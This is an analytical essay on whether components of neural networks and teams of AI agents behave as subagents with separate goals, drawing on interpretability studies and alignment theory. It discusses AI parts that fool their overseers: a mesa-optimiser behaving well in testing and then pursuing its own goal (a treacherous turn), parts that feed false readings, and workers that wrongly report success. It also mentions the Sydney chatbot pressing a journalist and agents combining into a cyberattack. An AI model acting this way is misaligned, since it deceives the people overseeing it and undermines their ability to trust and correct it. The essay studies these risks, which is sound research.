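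*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that such a network's plan predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead. A follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains how the network builds the plan. The network contains many grids of numbers, called channels, each matching the layout of the board. A high number at a square in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Short pieces of path start at the boxes and at the marked squares, and grow a few squares at a time until they meet. A wall produces negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another route can replace it. When a box has two possible routes, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

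Clearing the stored values in the 59 channels that hold paths cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while clearing the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. When the researchers made the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a puzzle on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

The network as a whole therefore does well on James's test, because it keeps the same end and changes its route. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that it is a mesa-optimiser, and that its learned values differ harmlessly from the training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the path channels do not encode path length. The network usually takes the shorter route because the pieces of a short route meet sooner. The researchers exploited this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

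But none of its parts passes the test. A "push right" channel holds pieces of the paths for any boxes that need to go right, and has no route of its own to complete. Nothing in the mechanism works to restore a route once it has lost to a competing one, although the two routes look a little like rival agents while they compete.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. Changing the network's activity at the square where a future move would end had an unusually large effect on its choice of current move. The study examined only one line of play at a time, so it could not show whether the network compared alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) has since found evidence that the network considers several lines and can process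 information about positions up to seven moves ahead, depending on the position.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined puzzles that the network gets wrong to find out whether its look-ahead had failed or something had overruled it. According to the paper's subtitle, learned priors (general expectations about which moves are good) override the look-ahead. Two processes in one network can thus favour different moves. But they may serve the same goal, as two doctors who want to cure a patient can disagree about the treatment. The look-ahead process would have a separate goal if, after being overruled, it found some other way to get its move played.

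Language models show a simpler kind of planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a Qwen-3 model choosing between "a" and "an". Features for the word "accountant" are active before the model writes "an", and altering such features changes how likely it is to choose the correct article. The planned word is a target that affects behaviour, though the features seem to represent the word in general, not specifically as part of a plan. An experimenter could force the model to write "a" and check whether it still reaches the planned word by another route, perhaps by writing "a good accountant".

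### Self-repair in language models

Some parts of language models seem to make up for damage to others. Each layer reads a running total and adds its own contribution. The final total determines a score, called a logit, for every possible next word. Some contributions come from attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, gave 1,209 factual prompts to the language model Chinchilla 7B, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They disabled one layer of attention heads at a time by replacing its output with output from other prompts. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and layers that normally lower the leading word's score lowered it less. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. This is similar to how the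 newt's kidney duct keeps its width when its cells are fewer and larger. The compensation is puzzling because this kind of damage never occurs in ordinary use. Training methods that disable units at random could produce it, but Chinchilla's developers hadn't used them.

One cause is trivial. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the running total by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, express the change in a word's score as

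Δ = (S/S′ − 1)ℓ + (S/S′)d,

where ℓ is the original score, *d* is the change in the head's own contribution, and *S* and *S′* are the divisors before and after the damage. Suppose that ℓ is 10, *d* is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rescaling has made up 38% of the loss, although no other part of the model has responded to anything.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling explains up to about 30% of self-repair in ordinary text, but they measured how much of the disabled head's own effect rescaling restores, so its share of the repair could be higher. Newer studies of narrower tasks give lower figures. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) disabled ten heads in GPT-2 XL and measured 0.97 logits of repair, of which rescaling accounted for about 0.14, or 14%. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026)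 put rescaling's share at 4.5% at most in the responses they checked. The models and methods differ, so there is no single correct percentage, but most of the repair in these newer experiments must have another cause.

Even then, the other parts may not be reacting to damage. For example, one component might add 1 to a word's score, and a later component might respond by subtracting 0.7. If a researcher removes the first component, the later one has nothing to respond to and stops subtracting. The score falls by only 0.3, so the later component appears to have made up for the other 0.7.

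Ahmad and colleagues tested this explanation by turning a signal down gradually instead of deleting it. Four language models judged whether statements were true or false. The researchers found one or two neurons in each model that carried much of the answer, and set the strength of their signal, λ, to different values. At 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it doesn't favour either answer, and at −1 it favours the wrong one. The contribution of a later component *r* to the right answer came close to a straight line:

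E = own + γλ.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. For example, if "own" is 0.5 and γ is −1, the component lowers the right answer's score by 0.5 when the signal is normal and raises it by 0.5 when λ is 0. The component does not switch on at any point. Even before anyone disturbed the model, the connections between components partly predicted how steep the slopes would be. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the passive release of an opposition that was already there, though they tested this mainly on one task.

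A straight line doesn't rule out a goal, because a simple controller also responds in proportion to an error. The line's position is better evidence against one. The component in the example has no effect when λ is 0.5. If that were its setpoint, it would keep weakening correct answers in an undamaged model, like a thermostat that keeps cooling a room already at the right temperature. The component also can't measure the effect of its own output, because information passes through the layers in only one direction while the model predicts a word.

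The network as a whole does have other ways to reach the right answer, even if each head keeps following the same rule. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined eight known backup heads in a small GPT-2 model. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model barely separated the backups from the rest, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much more important they became after the researchers removed three main heads scored 0.94.

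Larger models seem to repair themselves less when attention heads are disabled. Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". They disabled heads that retrieve the right name in six Pythia models, and compared the models where the lost contribution was 0.5 logits. Other heads, called copy-suppression heads, normally lower the right name's score, but lower it less when the retrieving heads are disabled.

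| | Pythia with 410 million parameters | Pythia with 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution removed | 0.50 logits | 0.50 logits |
| Loss left after suppression eases | About 0.14 | Almost 0.45 |
| Loss left in the final answer | None (a gain of about 0.05) | About 0.38 |

Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models overshoot the right answer and then correct themselves, which leaves more suppression to release when a component is damaged. Larger models seem to need less correction. If components had the goal of repairing damage, more parameters should, if anything, have made that goal easier to pursue. Self-repair is therefore some evidence that components change their means, but little evidence that any of them has a target. It also restores the whole model's answer rather than serving a goal of the component's own.

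### Several voices in one chain of reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports that these steps often read like a conversation. The study compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with similar models without reasoning training on 8,262 problems. Another language model counted the questions, changes of perspective, disagreements and reconciliations in the text. After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's text was about 35 percentage points more likely than its counterpart's to contain questions followed by answers, and 21 points more likely to contain changes of perspective.

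The judge also divided the text into voices, and found seven when DeepSeek-R1 rewrote a sentence about hatred. One proposed livelier wording, and another objected that "deep-seated" added an idea that wasn't in the original. At least these two voices seem to have different goals.

Kim and colleagues then altered a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They amplified a feature linked to expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", while the model solved arithmetic puzzles. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and all four kinds of conversational behaviour increased. Habits such as checking results and abandoning failed approaches also increased, and these might have improved the answers without any help from a "society". However, using a statistical model, the researchers attribute only about 22% of the gain to the habits they measured.

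In another experiment, the researchers trained a small model, rewarding only correct answers and proper formatting. Questions and disagreements became more common, but reconciliation hardly increased. By step 120, the judge saw two characters who referred to themselves as "we".

This is the best evidence so far for parts with different goals, but it is weaker than it looks. A novelist can write an argument between two characters while pursuing a single aim. The judge was good at counting speakers in transcripts of human debates, but that doesn't show it would count only one when a single author writes several voices. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion.

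Changes of approach are easier to see in the whole text than in any one voice, since it is the model that gives up a failed approach and tries another. An experimenter could test a single voice by deleting its objection partway through and letting the model continue. If the same objection kept coming back in different words after repeated deletions, the voice would have something like a target. If it came back even after the user had said that adding new ideas was fine, that would be better evidence that the voice had a separate goal.

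### One planner with changing goals

Some critics doubt that "agent" is a useful word for the parts of any mind. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit has called for a mathematical theory of agents made of agents, and one commentator replied that even the human mind fits that description badly. The commentator expects the first AI systems with general human-level ability to have separate components with different abilities and tendencies, but nothing that behaves much like an agent.

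In a related discussion, two commentators argued that subagency in humans is mostly sequential, because a person has one planning system that different goals take turns using. They said that multi-step planning needs a network of widely connected brain areas, which can work on only one plan at a time. Other goals can interrupt, but they don't make their own plans in the background.

People sometimes seem to scheme against themselves. Someone who is trying to save money may feel an urge to order a pizza quickly, before they think about the price. The sequential account can explain this without a hidden planner. If pausing to think has often meant not getting pizza, pausing may have come to feel unpleasant. Another participant objected that drives compete in parallel. At bedtime, a person can want to sleep because they are tired and, at the same time, want to stay up because they dread the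 next day.

Part of this disagreement is about how much something has to do to count as an agent. Thirst doesn't plan, but it pushes a person to correct a shortage of water while other drives are active. That is enough for a goal in the cybernetic sense. The sequential account is therefore a good argument against the existence of parts that reason separately, but a weaker one against the existence of parts that only regulate something.

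A single system pursuing different goals explains the behaviour of these networks at least as well as several agents would. The Sokoban network uses one planning procedure for all its boxes. In Kobayashi and colleagues' experiments, the same frozen network headed for a new destination whenever the controller changed its signal. A reasoning model writes all its voices with the same parameters, one word at a time.

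### Cells and components have different histories

Cells also have a different history from attention heads, which have never had to work outside their network. The ancestors of animal cells lived alone, and each had to feed itself, repair itself and reproduce. They had goals of their own before they were part of a body.

Training also gives a head little reason to develop a separate end. The usual method changes each parameter *w* by

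Δw = −η ∂L/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step and *L*, the loss, measures the error of the whole network's output. Every component learns from the same *L*. A head that became better at something with no effect on the output would gain nothing from it. In a body, by contrast, a mutant cell that divides faster leaves more descendants even if it harms the animal, which is one reason tumours grow. Ordinary training has no obvious equivalent.

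This is a good reason to expect fewer subagents in networks than in bodies, but it isn't decisive. Natural selection has also acted on whole animals for hundreds of millions of years, and they still contain many local regulators, because local regulation helps the animal. Training could likewise produce a component with its own target if that reduced the loss on the training data. The target would most likely be noticeable in unfamiliar situations, where pursuing it no longer helped the network. Most of the experiments on self-repair used familiar kinds of text, so they were poorly suited to finding such a component.

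The contrast is also weaker for some AI systems than for others. Language models learn from the writing of many people who had their own aims, so the voices in a reasoning model may have inherited different aims, while its attention heads could not have. Designers can reward parts separately, as Dayan and Hinton did with their workers. The contrast is weaker still for a team of AI agents built from separately trained models, because each model could work alone before it joined the team, as the ancestors of cells did before there were bodies.

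## When an agent and its parts want different things

A part that can do more by itself is more useful to the whole, but it can also do more damage if its goal differs from the whole's. Demski and Garrabrant (2018), in *Subsystem Alignment*, call the problem of preventing such conflicts subsystem alignment. They also discuss it in *Embedded Agency* (2019), which criticises theories that treat an agent as cleanly separate from its environment. A real agent is a physical thing made of parts, and those parts can work against each other.

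In their example, an agent that builds houses might divide the work by creating a subagent that cares only about stairs. A weak subagent would build good stairs, but a very capable one would have no reason to leave any timber for the roof.

Demski and Garrabrant give three reasons why a system might end up with a part whose goal differs from its own. First, splitting a task into subgoals may be the only efficient way to do it. Second, a part small enough to be useful can't represent the system's entire goal, so it works towards a stand-in, and it may learn to convince the rest of the system that it has done its job instead of doing it. Third, designers often find parts by search, as in training, and may end up with a mesa-optimiser whose objective differs from theirs.

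Demski and Garrabrant also warn against designs that work only while the parts are about equally capable. Suppose one part of a system forms beliefs about how things are going and another acts to make things go well. If the acting part becomes much more capable, fooling the other part may be easier for it than improving anything. They admit that treating these two parts as separate agents isn't very realistic. But a similar imbalance occurs in generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake pictures and another tries to spot them. If either gets too strong, training can fail because there is no longer a useful signal to learn from.

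The AI researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on *Subsystem Alignment*, objected that the argument assumes subagents have long-term goals. A stair-builder with one day to work and a fixed pile of timber, for example, has little to gain from fighting over the roof. This is a good objection for parts that people design, which Demski and Garrabrant agree may not be very hard to align. It is less reassuring about parts that a search has found, because nobody chose their time limits.

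Testing alone can't show that such a part is trustworthy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a program that should print 1 forever, where a single 0 would be catastrophic. The longest a program can run before printing its first 0 grows faster than any computable function of the program's length, so no practical period of observation could rule out a late failure. This is a worst case, and it applies only to someone who can't understand the program. Researchers who can trace a mechanism, as they have begun to do in the Sokoban network, have other evidence.

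### Sharing the goal or shaping the options

If a part's only goal is to build stairs, designers can replace that goal with the whole system's, so that the part builds stairs only because houses need them. They can also leave its goal unchanged and shape its options, as Levin thinks tissues do with cells.

If a part shares the house-building agent's goal, it becomes a second house-building agent inside the first. It has to think about the whole house, which defeats much of the purpose of dividing the work. Even parts with identical goals can get in each other's way if they have different information. One might save timber for the roof while another, expecting a delivery, uses it up.

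A part with exactly the same goal as the whole gains nothing by deceiving it. But a capable part with a slightly different goal might behave well during testing so that its designers keep it, then pursue its own goal afterwards. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a treacherous turn.

Shaping the options demands less of the part, which needn't have any concept of a house. But it works only if the part takes its landscape as given. Consider again the tissue that measures a quantity *q*, compares it with a target *M* and sets its cells' landscape to h = k(M − q), with each cell settling at *h*. Suppose the cells can also add a false amount *m* to the measurement. With an outside disturbance *d*, the true quantity now settles at

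q = (kM + d − km)/(1 + k).

When *k* is 9, a disturbance of size 1 shifts *q* by only 0.1, but a false reading of size 1 shifts it by 0.9. These two fractions always add up to one, so a whole that responds more strongly to its readings resists disturbances better but is more vulnerable to false readings. With no disturbance and *m* equal to *M*, *q* and *h* are both zero. The cells then rest where they would without steering, and the tissue's measured state is at its target.

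Cells can do something like this only by accident, for instance through a mutation, but a part that can plan might do it deliberately. Even a part that can't alter the landscape might exploit its knowledge of it. In the earlier example, a signal had to last about five units of time to carry a part past the midpoint between two hollows. A part that knew when the signal would end, and could resist it until then, would stay in its original hollow.

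A designer who shares the goal with a part therefore has to check that the part has the right one, while a designer who shapes the part's options has to keep the measurements out of its reach. One writer on subagents warns that close control usually blocks many good options along with a few bad ones. The writer recommends choosing parts for qualities such as honesty, but bases this mainly on personal observation.

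### What Kulveit asks of a theory

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit argues that we lack the mathematics to describe conflicts like these. Game theory covers agents on the same level, such as two companies or two countries. *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group*, from the group Kulveit co-founded, calls this the "horizontal" direction and says nothing comparable exists for the relation between a composite agent and its parts.

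Kulveit is interested in systems where it helps to describe both the whole and its parts as having beliefs and goals. He wants a theory of them to do three things:

- **Use the same kind of mathematical object at every level.** If voters are agents but the result of their vote is a contract, the theory fails, because a contract can't then be a member of a larger group of agents.
- **Represent beliefs and goals.** Cartesian frames, a formalism by Garrabrant, can describe an agent's possible actions but not what it is trying to achieve.
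- **Describe realistic conflicts between levels.** A company may want more loyal employees, for example, so a level must be able to have goals about another level.

The hardest case Kulveit gives, in Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, is a cult whose members approve of what they are doing. He thinks they have lost some of their agency to the cult. This loss does not show up in a theory that describes each person by a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how much the person values it, because the cult and its members agree completely. Watson's definition of agency has the same weakness. It measures how well the parts achieve what they are trying to do, so a cult could raise its score by changing what its members want.

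Kulveit counts cancer as the opposite failure, in which a part breaks its agreement with the whole. Koestler named both dangers in 1969 but had no way to measure them.

Existing theories only partly explain how agents can be made of other agents. Social choice theory describes how individual preferences combine into a group decision, but not how the group then acts on its members. Market models include both directions of influence, since traders set prices and prices affect traders. But these traders can usually only buy and sell, while people also talk, advise each other and sabotage themselves. Kulveit is more hopeful about active inference, in which perceiving and acting both reduce errors in an agent's predictions. A goal is then a prediction that the agent makes true instead of revising. For example, a person whose body temperature falls puts on a sweater instead of coming to expect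 a colder body. A goal in this sense is close to a setpoint, though Kulveit doesn't claim to have a finished theory of agents made of agents.

Kulveit's practical worry is that AI systems receive conflicting wishes with no stated way to resolve them, so almost anything a system does will agree with one of them. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, once tried to persuade a New York Times journalist to get divorced. Kulveit doesn't dispute the common view that this was a failure, but points out that it served some of the wishes involved: Microsoft had asked for engaging conversation, and the journalist got a famous story.

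Kulveit also worries about companies and states that move their thinking from people to AI. They treat people well partly because they need them, and after such a move they might continue as agents while the people in them lose influence. He compares this to countries rich in oil or diamonds, whose governments depend less on their citizens. Filan replied that Norway and Australia are rich in resources and democratic. Kulveit suggested that such countries had typically built good institutions before they became rich in resources, in which case the order would matter.

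### Two players and a pair

In a comment on Kulveit's essay, the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a very simple model that meets some of his requirements. It asks when an observer can say that a decision was intentional. Let *D* be the set of decisions open to an agent, *W* the set of possible worlds and *O* the set of outcomes. A known process *G* gives the probability of each outcome for each decision and world. The observer can ascribe intent to a decision *d\** if there is some belief ζ and some utility function *u* for which *d\** is the only decision that maximises

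E[u(o)], with w drawn from ζ(d) and o drawn from G(d, w).

The belief ζ may depend on *d*, so the agent may expect the world to differ according to what it decides.

The same definition works for a group. The group's decision is the combination of its members' decisions, and its "world" includes the decisions of everyone outside it. A person, a pair and a company are therefore the same kind of object, as Kulveit wants, and each can have a belief and a goal.

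Kosoy's example is based on matching pennies. Each of two players shows heads, shows tails or flips a coin. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players flip. The player who wants a match can have intent if they believe that the opponent will anticipate any definite choice:

| Own decision | What the player expects the opponent to show | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
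| Heads | Tails | 0 |
| Tails | Heads | 0 |
| Flip | Heads | 1/2 |

Flipping is the single best decision here. The other player can also have intent, with the opposite belief. Each player's belief must depend on that player's own decision. If a player thought the opponent would show heads with some fixed probability *p*, then heads would win with probability *p*, tails with probability 1 − *p* and flipping with probability 1/2, so flipping could never beat both heads and tails.

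Now treat the pair as one agent. There is nothing outside it to have beliefs about, so only the utilities matter. If both players flip, the pair's expected utility is

[u(HH) + u(HT) + u(TH) + u(TT)]/4.

Flipping is never the pair's only best decision, whatever utilities we choose. Its expected utility is an average over the four outcomes, which can't be greater than the utility of the best one, and the pair could have chosen that outcome directly. So the pair can't have intent, even though both players can. If both players show heads instead, the pair can have intent too, since an agent that valued HH above everything else would choose it.

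The model captures how a collection of agents can fail to be an agent. But whether the group counts as an agent in the model depends on what lies outside it. Suppose a third person tries to guess both coins, and the pair believes this person can anticipate any choice made without flipping. The pair then avoids a correct guess with probability 3/4 if both players flip, 1/2 if one flips and zero if neither does, so the same two flips could now be a joint decision to be unpredictable.

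The model's test for intent is also too easy to pass. A player who shows heads whatever happens passes it without ever correcting anything. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) uses a more demanding definition, under which a non-trivial agent must change its behaviour in some circumstances, and its responses must be the ones we would predict from its goal. A group counts as one agent if a simpler model that replaces the group with a single agent still correctly captures the causes and effects.

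They apply this to a common reinforcement learning design with two parts. The "actor" chooses actions that the "critic" will rate highly, and the critic tries to predict rewards accurately. Neither part is trying to get reward, but the pair acts as though it were. Suppose two actions earn rewards of 1 and 3. An accurate critic rates them at 1 and 3, so the actor takes the second. If someone raises the first reward to 5, the critic changes its rating and the actor switches to the first action.

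The actor and critic together have a goal that neither has alone. This is a simple case of steering by changing options, because the critic's ratings determine which actions are attractive to the actor. It can fail if the critic wrongly rates the second action at zero, since the actor then never tries it. The critic predicts the first action's reward perfectly and the actor gets the highest rating on offer, so neither can do better by its own standard, and the pair keeps earning 1 instead of 3.

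### Committees and coalitions

Many theories assume that a rational agent must have a utility function. John Wentworth once argued that a group of agents can make consistent choices without a utility function, and *Why Not Subagents?* explains why he changed his mind. In its example, two people, David and John, share a pizza and receive random offers to swap it for another, and either of them can veto a swap.

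| | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Utility for David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

John and David will both swap mushroom for pepperoni. But John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes the reverse, so the pair keeps whichever of those two toppings it already has. The pair's preferences are incomplete but not circular, so nobody can charge the pair for a series of swaps that ends where it began.

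No single utility function describes the pair's preferences. If having no agreed preference between two options meant that they had equal utility, mushroom would equal anchovy and anchovy would equal pepperoni. Mushroom would then equal pepperoni, yet both people prefer pepperoni. Wentworth concluded that any system with consistent but incomplete preferences could be viewed as a committee like this one.

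Nate Soares later persuaded Wentworth that such a committee would not stay as it is. John can promise to stop vetoing some changes from mushroom to anchovy, and David can do the same for changes from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose each promise affects an extra 10% of cases. The two then get anchovy as often as before, mushroom 10 percentage points less often, and pepperoni 10 points more often. Both gain 0.1 in average utility. Wentworth argues that groups will keep making such deals until one utility function describes the whole group.

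The argument works only if the members plan ahead, agree roughly on which offers are coming, and keep their promises. If it held generally, it would matter for AI safety, because Elliott Thornley proposed using incomplete preferences to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down. Such a system might have a reason to fill the gaps in its own preferences. One reply is that an agent can keep the gaps and still follow a rule that guarantees it couldn't have done better, given what it knew and valued. The deals leave the committee better off than its original rule did, but that doesn't prove every agent with incomplete preferences has to make them.

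Richard Ngo doubts that groups of agents should become a single utility maximiser. *Coalitional agency* treats an agent's goals as subagents that bargain with one another and try to protect their interests. Ngo has since illustrated the problem with merging through Alice and Bob, who each value cake in proportion to how much they get. If they merge into an agent that weights Alice's utility at 0.6 and Bob's at 0.4, it gives Alice all the cake. If the weights are equal, the agent is indifferent to how the cake is split, so even a tiny bribe could determine the split.

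This result depends heavily on the assumption about how people value cake. If each person's utility is the square root of their share, the same weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give Alice about 69%, and equal weights give each of them half. A commentator on Ngo's proposal made the same general point. Ngo replied that merging would still reward Alice and Bob for lying about their utilities, and would tempt the loser to abandon the deal. He prefers procedures in which honesty is each person's best strategy. If one person cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece, for example, the cutter does best by cutting it evenly.

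Ngo describes his theory as speculative and names its weak points. It requires subagents that understand their situation well enough to bargain, and agreements that bind them without outside enforcement. It also requires that bargaining can affect how the agent's goals develop, although training can change a neural network regardless of any bargain among its parts. Not every agent is a coalition, since a simple chess program that searches through moves and scores them by a fixed formula is a useful agent with no bargaining parts. Researchers haven't found components capable of such bargaining inside trained networks, so the theory is easier to apply to groups of complete AI systems.

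### Teams of AI agents

Many AI systems now use a lead agent and several workers, each a language model with its own working memory. Anthropic described one in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). The lead agent reads the user's question, plans the research and starts the workers, giving each an objective, an answer format, advice on sources and tools, and limits on its task. The workers choose their own searches and report back.

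On Anthropic's internal test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 models led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. But such teams used about 15 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. In another test, token count alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's gain may therefore come from using more tokens rather than from dividing the work well.

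Early versions failed in ways that look more like poor management than conflicting goals. The lead agent sometimes started 50 workers for a simple question, and workers distracted each other with updates. When the lead agent gave only a short instruction to research a computer chip shortage, some workers duplicated each other's searches. More detailed instructions helped, so giving the parts more freedom isn't always better.

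Yubin Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with several kinds of team while keeping tools and token budgets the same. Teams with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On a planning task where each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse. This fits Simon's picture of stable subassemblies, since a team helps most when its members can finish useful work without waiting for one another.

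A lead agent can leave a lot for other agents to decide. In one project, according to its records, the lead sent out 58 builders and 15 agents to check the work. The lead took 1,026 turns, while the builders took 6,239, an average of more than 100 each. Apart from the initial assignments, the lead sent just 69 messages. The person in charge typed 40 prompts, about eight of which changed the project's direction.

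The largest published example is a team of about 10,000 agents that solved a famous mathematics problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds from a smooth start. OpenAI doesn't describe a lead agent. Its researchers divided the agents into groups whose members could message each other, and gave different groups different versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, while others tried to disprove it.

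Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, about fluids without friction, in roughly 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems and gave them this solution to work from. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and put these into new prompts. The group that found the final proof received such prompts and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 more hours to put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

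The agents working on the problem sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 48,000 tokens for every message sent. If 10,000 agents shared the work equally over the 88 hours, each sent about three messages an hour. Most of the writing was therefore work each agent did on its own between messages.

It is hard to say how much the team's organisation contributed, because OpenAI used a new and unusually capable model and reports no comparison with the same number of agents working separately. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* estimates that the computing cost several million dollars, and reports that the proof relied heavily on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

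### Orders or options?

A lead agent mostly gives a worker orders, which specify what to achieve and leave the worker to decide how. This is closer to the loop that gives a soldier's arm a new setpoint, or to the manager in feudal reinforcement learning, than to a tissue that tilts its cells' landscape. Unlike a cell, the worker can also read the order, and it often learns something about the larger purpose.

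Orders were only one of the influences on the agents in OpenAI's run. The solution to the simpler problem and the collected insights deformed the agents' options by making some approaches much easier without forcing any agent to use them. Isolating the agents from outside systems was a hard constraint. Moving them from one problem to another changed their goal.

The run also partly meets the conditions for steering by deformation. Many agents received the same prompts, and agents that can run code can presumably correct many of their own errors. The prompts also changed as the work progressed, but this feedback went through the researchers, who noticed the early success, judged that the larger problem was now the most promising, and redirected the agents. The higher level was therefore a mixture of people and software.

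An experiment could test whether workers use a method because they were told to or because it is the easiest one available. One team would receive a written instruction to use a certain method. Another would receive no instruction, but its shared notes would contain a half-finished solution that made the method easy. The experimenter would then erase some workers' recent memory, including any instruction. If the half-finished solution is influencing the second team, its workers should return to the method on their own, while workers in the first team should return to it only if someone repeats the instruction.

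Like the tissue whose cells can falsify its readings, a lead agent can also be misled by its parts, because it usually learns about progress from the workers' own reports. If a worker wrongly reports success, by mistake or otherwise, the search can end before the task is done. OpenAI's team had unusually good protection against this, because a computer could check every step of the proof without relying on any agent's report. As Quanta Magazine notes, people still have to confirm that the statement in the computer's language is the one they meant to prove. Most tasks people give to teams of agents have no check this strict.

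In Levin's account, cells help a misplaced organ because they can't tell its stress molecules from their own. But an AI agent that treated every message as an instruction would be easy for a rival to exploit. Kulveit's group has studied AI agents that negotiate over car sales, where an agent mustn't accept a deal just because the seller's agent insists it is wonderful. A useful part of an AI team has to accept influence from its own side and resist it from others, so it needs to know which side a message comes from.

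None of this shows that the workers' goals conflict with the team's. Many are copies of the same model, and each may exist for only one task, so Shah's objection applies to them. Conflicts are more likely when agents represent different users or compete. Jørgensen and colleagues cite work by Piatti and others on AI agents that quickly use up a shared resource even though each acts rationally. They also point out that cooperation can be dangerous, because agents that are harmless individually can combine their abilities to carry out a cyberattack.

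An experimenter could test whether a single worker has a goal of its own by cancelling its task halfway through and leaving its tools available. A worker that serves the team should stop or ask what to do next. If it instead kept building the stairs after the team had decided on a bungalow, and found new ways to build them when the experimenter took away its timber, it would be a subagent in the full sense.
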